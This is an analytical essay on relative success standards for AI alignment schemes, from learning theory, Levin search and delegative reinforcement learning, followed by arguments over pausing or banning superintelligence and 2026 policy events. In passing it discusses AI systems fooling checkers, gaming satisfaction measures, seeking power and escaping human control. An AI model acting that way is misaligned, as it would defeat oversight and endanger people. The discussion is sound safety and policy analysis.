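If scheme A works only in one world and scheme B only in another, neither meets the standard, because each fails where the other succeeds. A method that found out which world was real and then used the right scheme would meet it. Researchers in learning theory and computer science have worked out when a single method can match all the alternatives in this way, and what that requires.

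### Learning whenever learning is possible

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, applies a relative standard to programs that learn from examples. He reasons that anyone who sets out to achieve a goal has already assumed it is achievable, so they may as well rely on that assumption. The ideal strategy is then one that succeeds wherever any strategy could.

In Hanneke's setting, a learner receives a stream of items and predicts a label for each. A fixed but unknown rule determines the right labels. The learner succeeds on a stream if its average error shrinks to zero whatever the rule is. Suppose the items are whole numbers. If the stream keeps repeating the same ten numbers, a learner can memorise their labels. If every number is new and the rule could be anything, past labels don't help predict the next one, so every learner fails. Hanneke calls a learner optimistically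 universal if it succeeds on every stream where some learner does, so failing on a stream of all-new numbers doesn't disqualify it.

Whether such a learner exists depends on what information it receives. None exists if the learner has to stop adjusting its predictions after an initial training period. Hanneke constructs one that keeps adjusting as new items arrive, without receiving their labels. He left open the case in which the learner receives the correct label after each prediction, and in *Open Problem* (2021) he offered $5,000 for an answer. In *Universal Online Learning* (2022), Blanchard proved that an optimistically universal learner exists in that case too. It is a variant of a simple method that gives each item the label of the most similar earlier item.

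*Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) describes a later version by Hanneke and Wang in which the rule must come from a known set. A similar restriction might suit alignment, because an AI only needs to learn values that people could plausibly have, not every conceivable reward.

Sometimes no single learner can match all the others. Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023), in *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits*, study problems such as an online shop recommending a product to each customer. The shop learns whether the customer buys that product, but not whether they would have bought a different one, and tastes can change over time. Learning about each customer separately works for one kind of customer stream, and generalising across customers works for another. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no single algorithm succeeds on both, so these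 two approaches are in the same position as schemes A and B.

In one version of the problem, an algorithm can succeed wherever success is possible if it knows in advance how quickly a certain property of the stream settles down, but no algorithm can do so without knowing this. A builder might likewise fail the relative standard because they lack one fact about the world, however good the design is.

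### A search that needs a checker

In 1973, Leonid Levin stated a relative guarantee about speed, that for any search problem some algorithm is as fast as the best possible one, up to a constant factor and a small amount of added time. According to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), he gave no indication of how to do it. Levin later recalled that the idea grew out of Kolmogorov's work on measuring complexity with a universal computer.

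*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains the method. The search runs every possible program at once, giving each *l*-bit program a fraction 2^−*l* of the computer's time. It checks each answer as it appears and stops at the first correct one. If an *l*-bit program would find and check a correct answer in time *t*, the search takes at most 2^*l* × *t*.

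Suppose a 20-bit program could find the factors of a large number in one second. It gets about a millionth of the computer's time, so the search finishes within about 12 days. If the shortest program that fast is 100 bits long, the search could take up to about 40 sextillion years.

Training can reduce this delay. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) proves that the greatest possible speed-up doubles with each bit of information the training data shares with the solution. If training supplied 10 of the 20 bits, the limit would fall from 12 days to 17 minutes. The results cover tasks that come with a checker, such as writing code to pass a set of tests, but leave open the harder case in which an AI also has to learn what counts as a good answer.

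Much of alignment belongs to that harder case. Anyone can check two factors by multiplying them, but no comparable calculation confirms that an AI's aims are right. In *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano writes that even with a perfectly accurate model of a person and unlimited time to think, he doesn't know what algorithm could tell whether something the person said was a mistake. Anthropic notes that tasks like getting a model to report what it knows are hard to supervise. On those tasks, people's flawed judgement could lead them to miss an automated researcher's errors.

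Levin's search is also a bad idea with a checker that can be fooled. If a program that fools the checker is 10 bits shorter than an honest one, it gets 1,024 times as much computing time and will probably finish first. The search runs programs before anyone knows what they do, and some might do damage while they run.

Hutter's own algorithm looks for proofs that a program meets an exact specification, so it doesn't need to check each answer. It takes at most five times as long as the proven time limit of any provably correct program, plus extra time that can be enormous. But Hutter says it doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, and nobody has an exact specification of what people want.

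### Mistakes that can't be undone

Researchers who study agents often measure regret, which is the difference between what an agent earns on average and what the best policy for its environment would have earned. Suppose a game has two buttons, one that pays £1 every time and one that pays nothing. An agent that tries each button once and then sticks with the one that pays loses only £1, even if it plays a million rounds. Its regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run it does almost as well as someone who knew the right button from the start.

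*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two buttons, where pressing the wrong one ends all payments for good, whatever the agent does afterwards. Kosoy calls this a trap. In one environment the left button pays and the right one is the trap, and in the other the buttons are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before its first press. If it always starts with the left button, it loses all the available money in the second environment. If it tosses a coin, it loses half the money on average in each, or £500 over 1,000 rounds. Each environment has a perfect policy, but no agent can guarantee low regret in both.

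Most guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and ignoring disasters from earlier ones. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Such behavior would be unacceptable in surgery, and much worse in an AI that nobody could switch off.

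Kosoy's solution lets the agent hand some decisions to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. In the button game, the agent sees the advisor press the left button and so knows that button is safe.

In general, the agent keeps a list of hypotheses about both the environment and the advisor, and drops those that become too unlikely. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates. If the agent plans for T rounds, the number of delegations grows as T^¼ and total regret grows as T^¾. Ignoring constant factors, which may be large, an agent that plans for 10,000 rounds would delegate about 10 times and lose about 10% of the possible reward. With 100 million rounds, it would delegate about 100 times and lose about 1%.

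The proof assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list and that the advisor can recognise every trap. Kosoy notes that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can do. A task far beyond human ability may have no such advisor. The agent also takes only individual actions that the advisor might have taken, although it can combine them better. Like a quantilizer, it is therefore safest on work that people can already do.

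Experiments on AI systems too weak to cause a disaster are another way to learn without falling into a trap. They help only if the lessons still apply to stronger systems, which Yudkowsky doubts.

### As useful as someone who wants to help

Christiano set a relative standard for usefulness in a 2014 document, later abridged as *The Steering Problem*. He imagines a person, Hugh, and a set of black boxes that match Hugh's ability to answer questions, learn from examples and earn rewards. The problem is to use the boxes to write a program that is as useful as Hugh would be if he wanted to help. The program meets this standard for a task if people could efficiently adapt any project that relies on Hugh for that task to use the program instead. The adapted project must not need much more time, money or human labour, or have significant new side effects.

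The program only has to organise an academic conference if Hugh could, and in that case the builder can't attribute a failure to the boxes' lack of ability. Christiano thinks the difficulty lies in directing that ability. Specifying everything that makes a conference good might be impossible, and a program that imitates past organisers can't do better than they did. A program that maximises the satisfaction people report may do whatever makes the survey results look good. Even a box that could run any algorithm instantly wouldn't obviously solve the problem.

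When a system's abilities exceed a human's, there is no Hugh to compare it with. Christiano would like such a system to work towards its owner's interests and be nearly as effective as the best goal-directed system anyone could build with the same abilities. He also compares schemes with an unaligned benchmark, a specific way of building capable AI without making it safe, such as the video-scoring design. In *My research methodology*, he says it really matters whether the aligned version costs 1.01 times as much as the benchmark or 101 times as much. If the benchmark cost $1 billion, alignment would add $10 million in the first case and $100 billion in the second.

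*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) notes that a scheme might fall behind a benchmark because it is too expensive to train or because the system it produces isn't useful enough. These comparisons concern only cost and capability. On safety, Christiano still applies a worst-case standard and rejects any scheme that could plausibly lead to egregious misalignment, even if every other scheme has the same problem.

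Stuart Armstrong questioned whether an AI can stay aligned as its capacity grows. He was discussing Christiano's proposal that a person train a limited AI, which becomes a more powerful overseer when given extra computing time and then trains the next AI. Suppose the first reward matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances, and each stage passes it on faithfully. Eventually one of the AIs is powerful enough to create extraordinary circumstances, in which maximising that reward is disastrous. Because the reward never changed, Armstrong concluded that alignment has no clear meaning apart from capacity.

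Christiano replied that an aligned AI is one that tries its best to do what people want. It can do this without knowing exactly what they want, just as he could try to help an alien. If people could clearly see that maximising a reward would be worse for them than if they stayed in control, an AI that chose that reward for its successor would not have been trying its best.

This definition judges an AI by what it can do, so a weak AI isn't misaligned just because it failed to foresee something. But a well-meaning AI that fails to foresee a disaster can still cause one. Christiano accepted that a learned system might behave catastrophically in unfamiliar situations, and Armstrong said that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano saw this as a general problem of making machine learning reliable, which could arise even with the right reward. He asked whether researchers could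 treat it separately from the design of rewards. Armstrong didn't think so, and replied that if nothing was wrong with the reward, Christiano's proposal seemed needlessly complicated. Calling it a reliability problem may help researchers divide up the work, but developers would still have to solve it.

### Schemes that work by luck

If a scheme can be any program, "some scheme works" is almost trivially true. As long as a safe superintelligence is possible, some program would produce one, and a developer could type it by accident. Suppose you have one attempt to open a safe with a six-digit combination. Whatever the combination is, the scheme "enter that number" works. So each of the million possible worlds has a scheme that works, but any particular guess fails in 999,999 of them. Every guess therefore fails the relative standard, even though nobody could have known which number to enter.

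The mathematical models differ in how they account for luck. Hanneke allows a competing learner to be designed for a particular stream, but it must succeed under every labelling rule, so a learner with one lucky rule built in doesn't count. Levin's search competes even with programs that simply print the answer, but its guarantee is weaker for longer programs. If the answer is 1,000 random bits, the search may take about 2^1000 times as long as printing it. Regret compares an agent with the policy someone would choose if they already knew the environment, so two buttons are enough to defeat every agent.

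For alignment, a fairer comparison would include only schemes that builders had the resources to use and a reason to choose. One way to do this is to group worlds that look the same to builders at the start. A group is solvable if a single scheme within the builders' resources works in every world in it, and *S* has to work only in solvable groups. The million combinations then form one unsolvable group, so a wrong guess doesn't break the rule. If builders have the resources for an experiment that safely distinguishes the world where A works from the one where B works, the group is solvable, and a builder who picks A without running the experiment breaks the rule. Kosoy's advisor makes the group of two button games solvable in the same way.

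This rule ignores probabilities, though. Suppose A works in 99 of 100 equally likely worlds that look alike, and B works only in the other one. No scheme works in all 100, so the rule treats A and B as equally good. A better test would be whether a scheme's chance of success is close to the best that any feasible scheme could achieve on the same evidence. A passes this test with a 99% chance, and B fails with 1%.

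Developers could abuse any limit on the comparison. A company that spent a week on the problem and considered two schemes might claim that it could not have found anything better. It is reasonable to expect the company to know the published research and run obvious experiments, though it would be unfair to compare its work with Yudkowsky's textbook from the future. How good a scheme it can find depends partly on how long it is willing to wait.

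### When the best scheme is too dangerous

Hanneke defends his standard by saying that if an ideal strategy fails, no other could have succeeded, "so that nothing was lost". This makes sense for a program that predicts labels, because failing on an unlearnable stream usually does little harm, but the defense doesn't work when the attempt itself could kill people.

Suppose *S* works in every world where any scheme could, but there is a 30% chance that no scheme works. *S* meets the relative standard perfectly, yet using it to build a superintelligence would carry a 30% risk of disaster, far more than people tolerate from other technologies. A surgeon might offer an operation with a 70% chance of survival to a patient who would otherwise die within weeks, but should not offer one that risky for a sore knee, even if no surgeon could do it more safely.

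The relative standard can help developers choose between schemes, but they also have to compare the best scheme with not building the AI. That requires estimating how likely it is that no scheme works, and a universal objection is evidence about that likelihood. Hanneke argues that no statistical test can reliably show whether a stream of data is learnable, so people who use his learner have to assume that it is. Developers who likewise assumed that some alignment scheme works would be treating that 30% risk as zero.

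## From universal objections to pausing or never building superintelligence

If developers can't assume that some alignment scheme works, they have to consider not building a superintelligence, either for now or ever. Some people who favour this think alignment is impossible, some think it is beyond anyone's present skill, and others think researchers could manage it with more time. Each belief supports a different policy, and an argument against one policy may not apply to the others.

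### Never, not yet, or more slowly

Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control indefinitely. He therefore wants people never to build one, and instead to develop narrow AI tools for particular problems, such as curing a disease.

Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes a related argument in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023). He considers AI machinery that can repair and reproduce itself without people. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, so conditions that suit such machinery would often harm living things. Machines that happened to change their surroundings in their own favour would last longer and spread further, whatever goals they started with. Ellen argues that no control system could detect and correct all these changes, so people would eventually die out.

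This requires a strong premise, because a control system may not have to catch every change to stop the machines from drifting too far. Cells that divide too fast have an advantage over their neighbours, yet most people's bodies keep them in check for decades. But bodies can't do this forever, and Ellen's claim is about the very long run.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone. They compare today's AI researchers to alchemists, who failed because they didn't understand chemistry, not because chemistry was impossible. They want an international treaty that would halt development, require monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024, and ban publishing research on more powerful AI methods. In principle, the halt could end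 once people understood the problem much better.

The argument from lack of time supports a weaker demand. On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing this down, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they disagree among themselves. One OpenAI employee who signed opposes stopping and fears "endless unachievable gates". Another thinks people may soon want an indefinite ban.

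Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He thinks researchers can still learn a great deal from existing models. He writes that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

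Whether slowing down is enough depends on how hard alignment is. Soares complains that the July statement makes the problem sound manageable by ordinary means. He thinks security measures and oversight would be futile once AIs were rapidly improving themselves. He also says officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was 2–20% or 90%. If Yampolskiy is right, slowing down only postpones the disaster.

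### The case against slowing down

US officials and technology executives have repeatedly argued that a slowdown could give China a decisive advantage. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the same proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That description has some basis, since Amodei wants tighter limits on the chips China can buy.

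Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. In this dilemma, two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. This gives a company good reason not to expect much from slowing down alone, but it isn't an objection to an agreement that binds both companies, which the July signatories want to make possible.

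Amodei opposes a full pause. In November 2026 he called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it bound everyone. Such a pause would largely remove the worry about authoritarian states, but his other two reasons would remain. Zvi also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe AI is possible or how he would find out if it wasn't, which someone who accepted a universal objection would want to know.

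A pause could also delay cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would speed up medical research, some people will die during a pause who could otherwise have lived. The pause has to reduce the risk of disaster by enough to justify those deaths.

Other critics distrust the companies' motives. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win regulations that would suit it. He also thought predictions that AI would destroy humanity had turned out wrong. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere. Even if they weren't, their motives wouldn't show that the danger isn't real. Failed predictions are a better reason for doubt, but humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about a superintelligence that nobody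 has built.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, fears that enforcing a ban would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power. He nevertheless signed the July statement because he thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down.

### What would end a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would end only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported building it. It has more than 70,000 signatures. Its supporters include Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), as well as Steve Bannon.

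Someone who is certain that alignment is impossible could never agree with such a consensus. They could still recognise that most scientists disagreed with them, so the condition could be met over their objections. How easily it could be met depends on what "broad" means. Suppose 10% of scientists accept an impossibility argument and will never change their minds. The others could still reach a consensus if it required 80% of scientists, but if it required 95%, no discovery could end the prohibition.

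People who are less than certain can change their minds, but the surer they are, the more evidence they need. Suppose researchers get a result that is 20 times as likely if a universal objection is wrong as if it is right. Someone who was 90% sure of the objection should then be 31% sure, while someone who was 99.9% sure should still be 98% sure. If the objection is that control will fail eventually, even a century of success is consistent with it, and only a mistake in the argument could refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is easier to answer because it is about present understanding, which can improve.

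Ball objected to the statement mainly because he read it as banning superintelligence until someone proved it safe, and he worried that researchers couldn't do their work under that condition. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes him as saying he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". Zvi, who signed, doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe either. He wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with other technologies.

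A reader of Zvi's post asks whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, ever met both conditions. Probably few did, which suggests the test is too strict for ordinary technologies. It may not be too strict for superintelligence, which carries a risk of killing everyone that mobile phones did not.

A harder problem is that the most direct evidence about a superintelligence would come from running one, which the prohibition rules out. Scientists would have to reach a consensus from theory and experiments on weaker systems. One Google DeepMind employee who signed the July statement wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

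Biologists once ended a pause on research without proof that the research was safe. In 1974, leading researchers called for a voluntary stop to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference the next year, scientists agreed to resume most of them, with stricter containment for riskier work. They had to agree only on the precautions each kind of experiment needed, not on whether genetic engineering in general was safe.

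OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want to limit how far AI can surpass people and raise the limit in steps as safety methods improve. Before each step, a company would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of the next level. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that companies calculate this measure differently.

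If the limit on AI capability rises in steps, someone who thinks debate will fail once judges can't follow the arguments could accept every step below that level. But each step may look much like the last until one is fatal. The limit is therefore only as reliable as the tests for the next level, which have to detect problems that haven't appeared yet.

### "Any treaty can be evaded"

A common objection to pausing is that someone will always cheat. Anthropic raised this problem in June 2026 while arguing that the world should have the option to pause. Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

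If the possibility of cheating were enough to defeat a pause, it would defeat every other treaty too, so this universal objection proves too much. The Montreal Protocol, under which countries agreed to phase out gases that destroy the ozone layer, worked even though somebody evaded it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

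An opponent can reply that some extra CFC-11 does limited damage, while one secret superintelligence could kill everyone. That difference is fair, and it means inspectors would have to catch every evasion large enough to produce a superintelligence, though not every small one.

Members of a research group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that a pause is feasible. They accept that a small model training on a single computer may be impossible to detect. But going well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and an evader would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else. The group recommends that manufacturers stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the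 most advanced chipmaking machines, so governments would have few places to watch.

They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 300,000 chips today, and the number halves every year. After ten years it would take about 300, which would be much easier to hide. A halt on chips alone would gradually stop working unless research on more efficient training methods slowed down too.

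In item 4 of his 2022 list, which is on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argued that people can't just "decide not to build AGI", because GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expected five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could. He thought that if all the powerful developers held back, this would only delay the disaster.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which governments should enforce by bombing rogue data centres if necessary. His view of what a successful halt would require has hardly changed since 2022, but he had treated it at the time as something people wouldn't do, and he later began asking them to do it. Item 4 already allowed that refusing to build would do more than delay disaster if hardware and software progress both stopped completely across the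 whole Earth. The controls on chips and published research in his 2025 book are aimed at these two kinds of progress.

Christiano had already questioned the priorities behind the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that not building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, because it needs international cooperation of a kind that has often failed. He thinks success would be unusual by historical standards, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. So someone who thinks alignment is almost hopeless can't dismiss a treaty merely because it is unlikely to work.

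### Survival stories and the case for alignment

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four survival stories. In two of them, a scientific barrier or a ban keeps AI from becoming extremely powerful. In the other two, AI becomes extremely powerful, but alignment or oversight keeps it from destroying humanity.

Their analysis covers the next few thousand years, and "destroy" includes permanently losing control of the future. A ban therefore has to last a very long time to count as survival by itself. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. A ten-year pause helps only if it makes one of the other stories more likely.

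Cappelen and colleagues give four reasons to doubt the alignment story, and Svarc replies to each in *Defending Alignment*. One of their reasons is that AIs will work for some people against others, so their goals will conflict with human goals. Svarc answers that nation-states also favour some people over others and come into conflict with people, but this alone doesn't show that states will destroy humanity. An argument about AI needs to explain how the conflict would lead to destruction. One possible explanation, which also applies to Grace's comparison between AI and corporations, is that states depend on people and a superintelligence might not.

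Cappelen and colleagues also argue that AIs will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Svarc accepts that power is useful but points out that a father who wants some money and influence to look after his children doesn't want unlimited amounts of either. Svarc says the argument works only if sacrificing humanity for power is the best option for a wide range of goals. That condition may be too strict. If each of a hundred powerful AIs independently had a 1% chance of having such a goal, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The others might be able to stop it, but then people would be relying on them to do so as well as on each AI's good intentions.

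The third reason Cappelen and colleagues give is that current alignment methods inspire little confidence. Svarc finds their evidence weak. In one example, a model learned to ask the user a question before working out a sum, even when it already had all the numbers. The model failed to do what people wanted, but that is far from having a goal of destroying them. About half the failures in a Google DeepMind list predate reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Cappelen and colleagues criticise.

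Finally, they expect developers to face strong pressure to build AIs that aren't indifferent to people. Svarc agrees, but he expects even stronger pressure to build AIs that don't want to destroy people.

Svarc shows that these four reasons don't justify great pessimism, though he doesn't claim to show that alignment will succeed. Alignment's chance of success affects the total risk. If every survival story has a 50% chance, as in the earlier example, raising alignment's chance to 80% would cut the risk of destruction from 6.25% to 2.5%.

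### Working out whether to pause

Suppose that if developers build a superintelligence now, there is a 20% chance that people survive. They could try to pause first. The pause has a 40% chance of holding, and research during it would raise the chance of survival to 50%. If the pause fails, the chance falls to 15%, perhaps because careful developers stopped while reckless ones carried on. The overall chance is then

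0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 15% = 29%

On these figures the pause is worth trying even though it will probably fail, because it needs only a little more than about a 14% chance of holding. But if a successful pause raised the chance of survival only to 25%, the overall chance of survival from trying one would be 19%, slightly worse than building now.

The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on what researchers do with the time. Zvi quotes someone who used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, wouldn't have changed anything. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents now speed up the best alignment researchers, and thinks an extra six months might be decisive.

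If alignment is impossible, the 29% becomes zero. Building now and building after a pause both end in disaster, although the pause delays it by a few years. Only a permanent halt can prevent it. The table assumes that an attempt at a permanent halt has a 20% chance of lasting, and that a failed attempt has the same result as a failed pause.

| Policy | Survival if alignment is possible | Survival if it is impossible | Survival if both are equally likely |
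|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Pause, then build | 29% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Try to halt permanently | 32% | 20% | 26% |

Doubt about whether alignment is possible halves the figures for building now and for pausing, so pausing remains better. It reduces the figure for a permanent halt much less, so a universal objection is a stronger argument for never building than for a temporary pause.

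The table covers only survival. A permanent halt would also give up everything an aligned superintelligence could do for people, so someone who thinks alignment is possible might prefer the pause despite its slightly lower figure. If alignment is possible but a permanent halt has only a 10% chance of lasting, the chance of survival under the halt would be 23.5%, which is lower than under the pause. People could also put off the choice by starting with a pause, using it to find out whether alignment is possible, and trying to extend it if it isn't.

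### Pauses and agreements up to December 2026

Nobody knows whether a pause would have a 40% chance of holding, and recent events provide only weak evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in in July forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In an early September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked AI companies to agree on a joint framework for slowing down.

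On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal safety controls and outside assessments. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* notes that the accord has no legal force, and cites the AI critic Gary Marcus's observation that it doesn't mention slowing down. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests this might protect them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A lawsuit already accuses four companies of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

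On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next major model by at least six weeks, until January. In the meantime, it would move staff to safety work and continue smaller research projects. He called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay may matter more than it used to.

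Amodei also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. He would let a regulator block models that reached certain capability levels without better safeguards. In its proposal for a rising limit, OpenAI doesn't explain what the government would do or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have started or when it actually starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. A company can keep a promise to delay training without anyone learning whether rivals would keep a similar promise to each other. A better test would be an agreement that let inspectors check several companies' training, even if it lasted only a few weeks.
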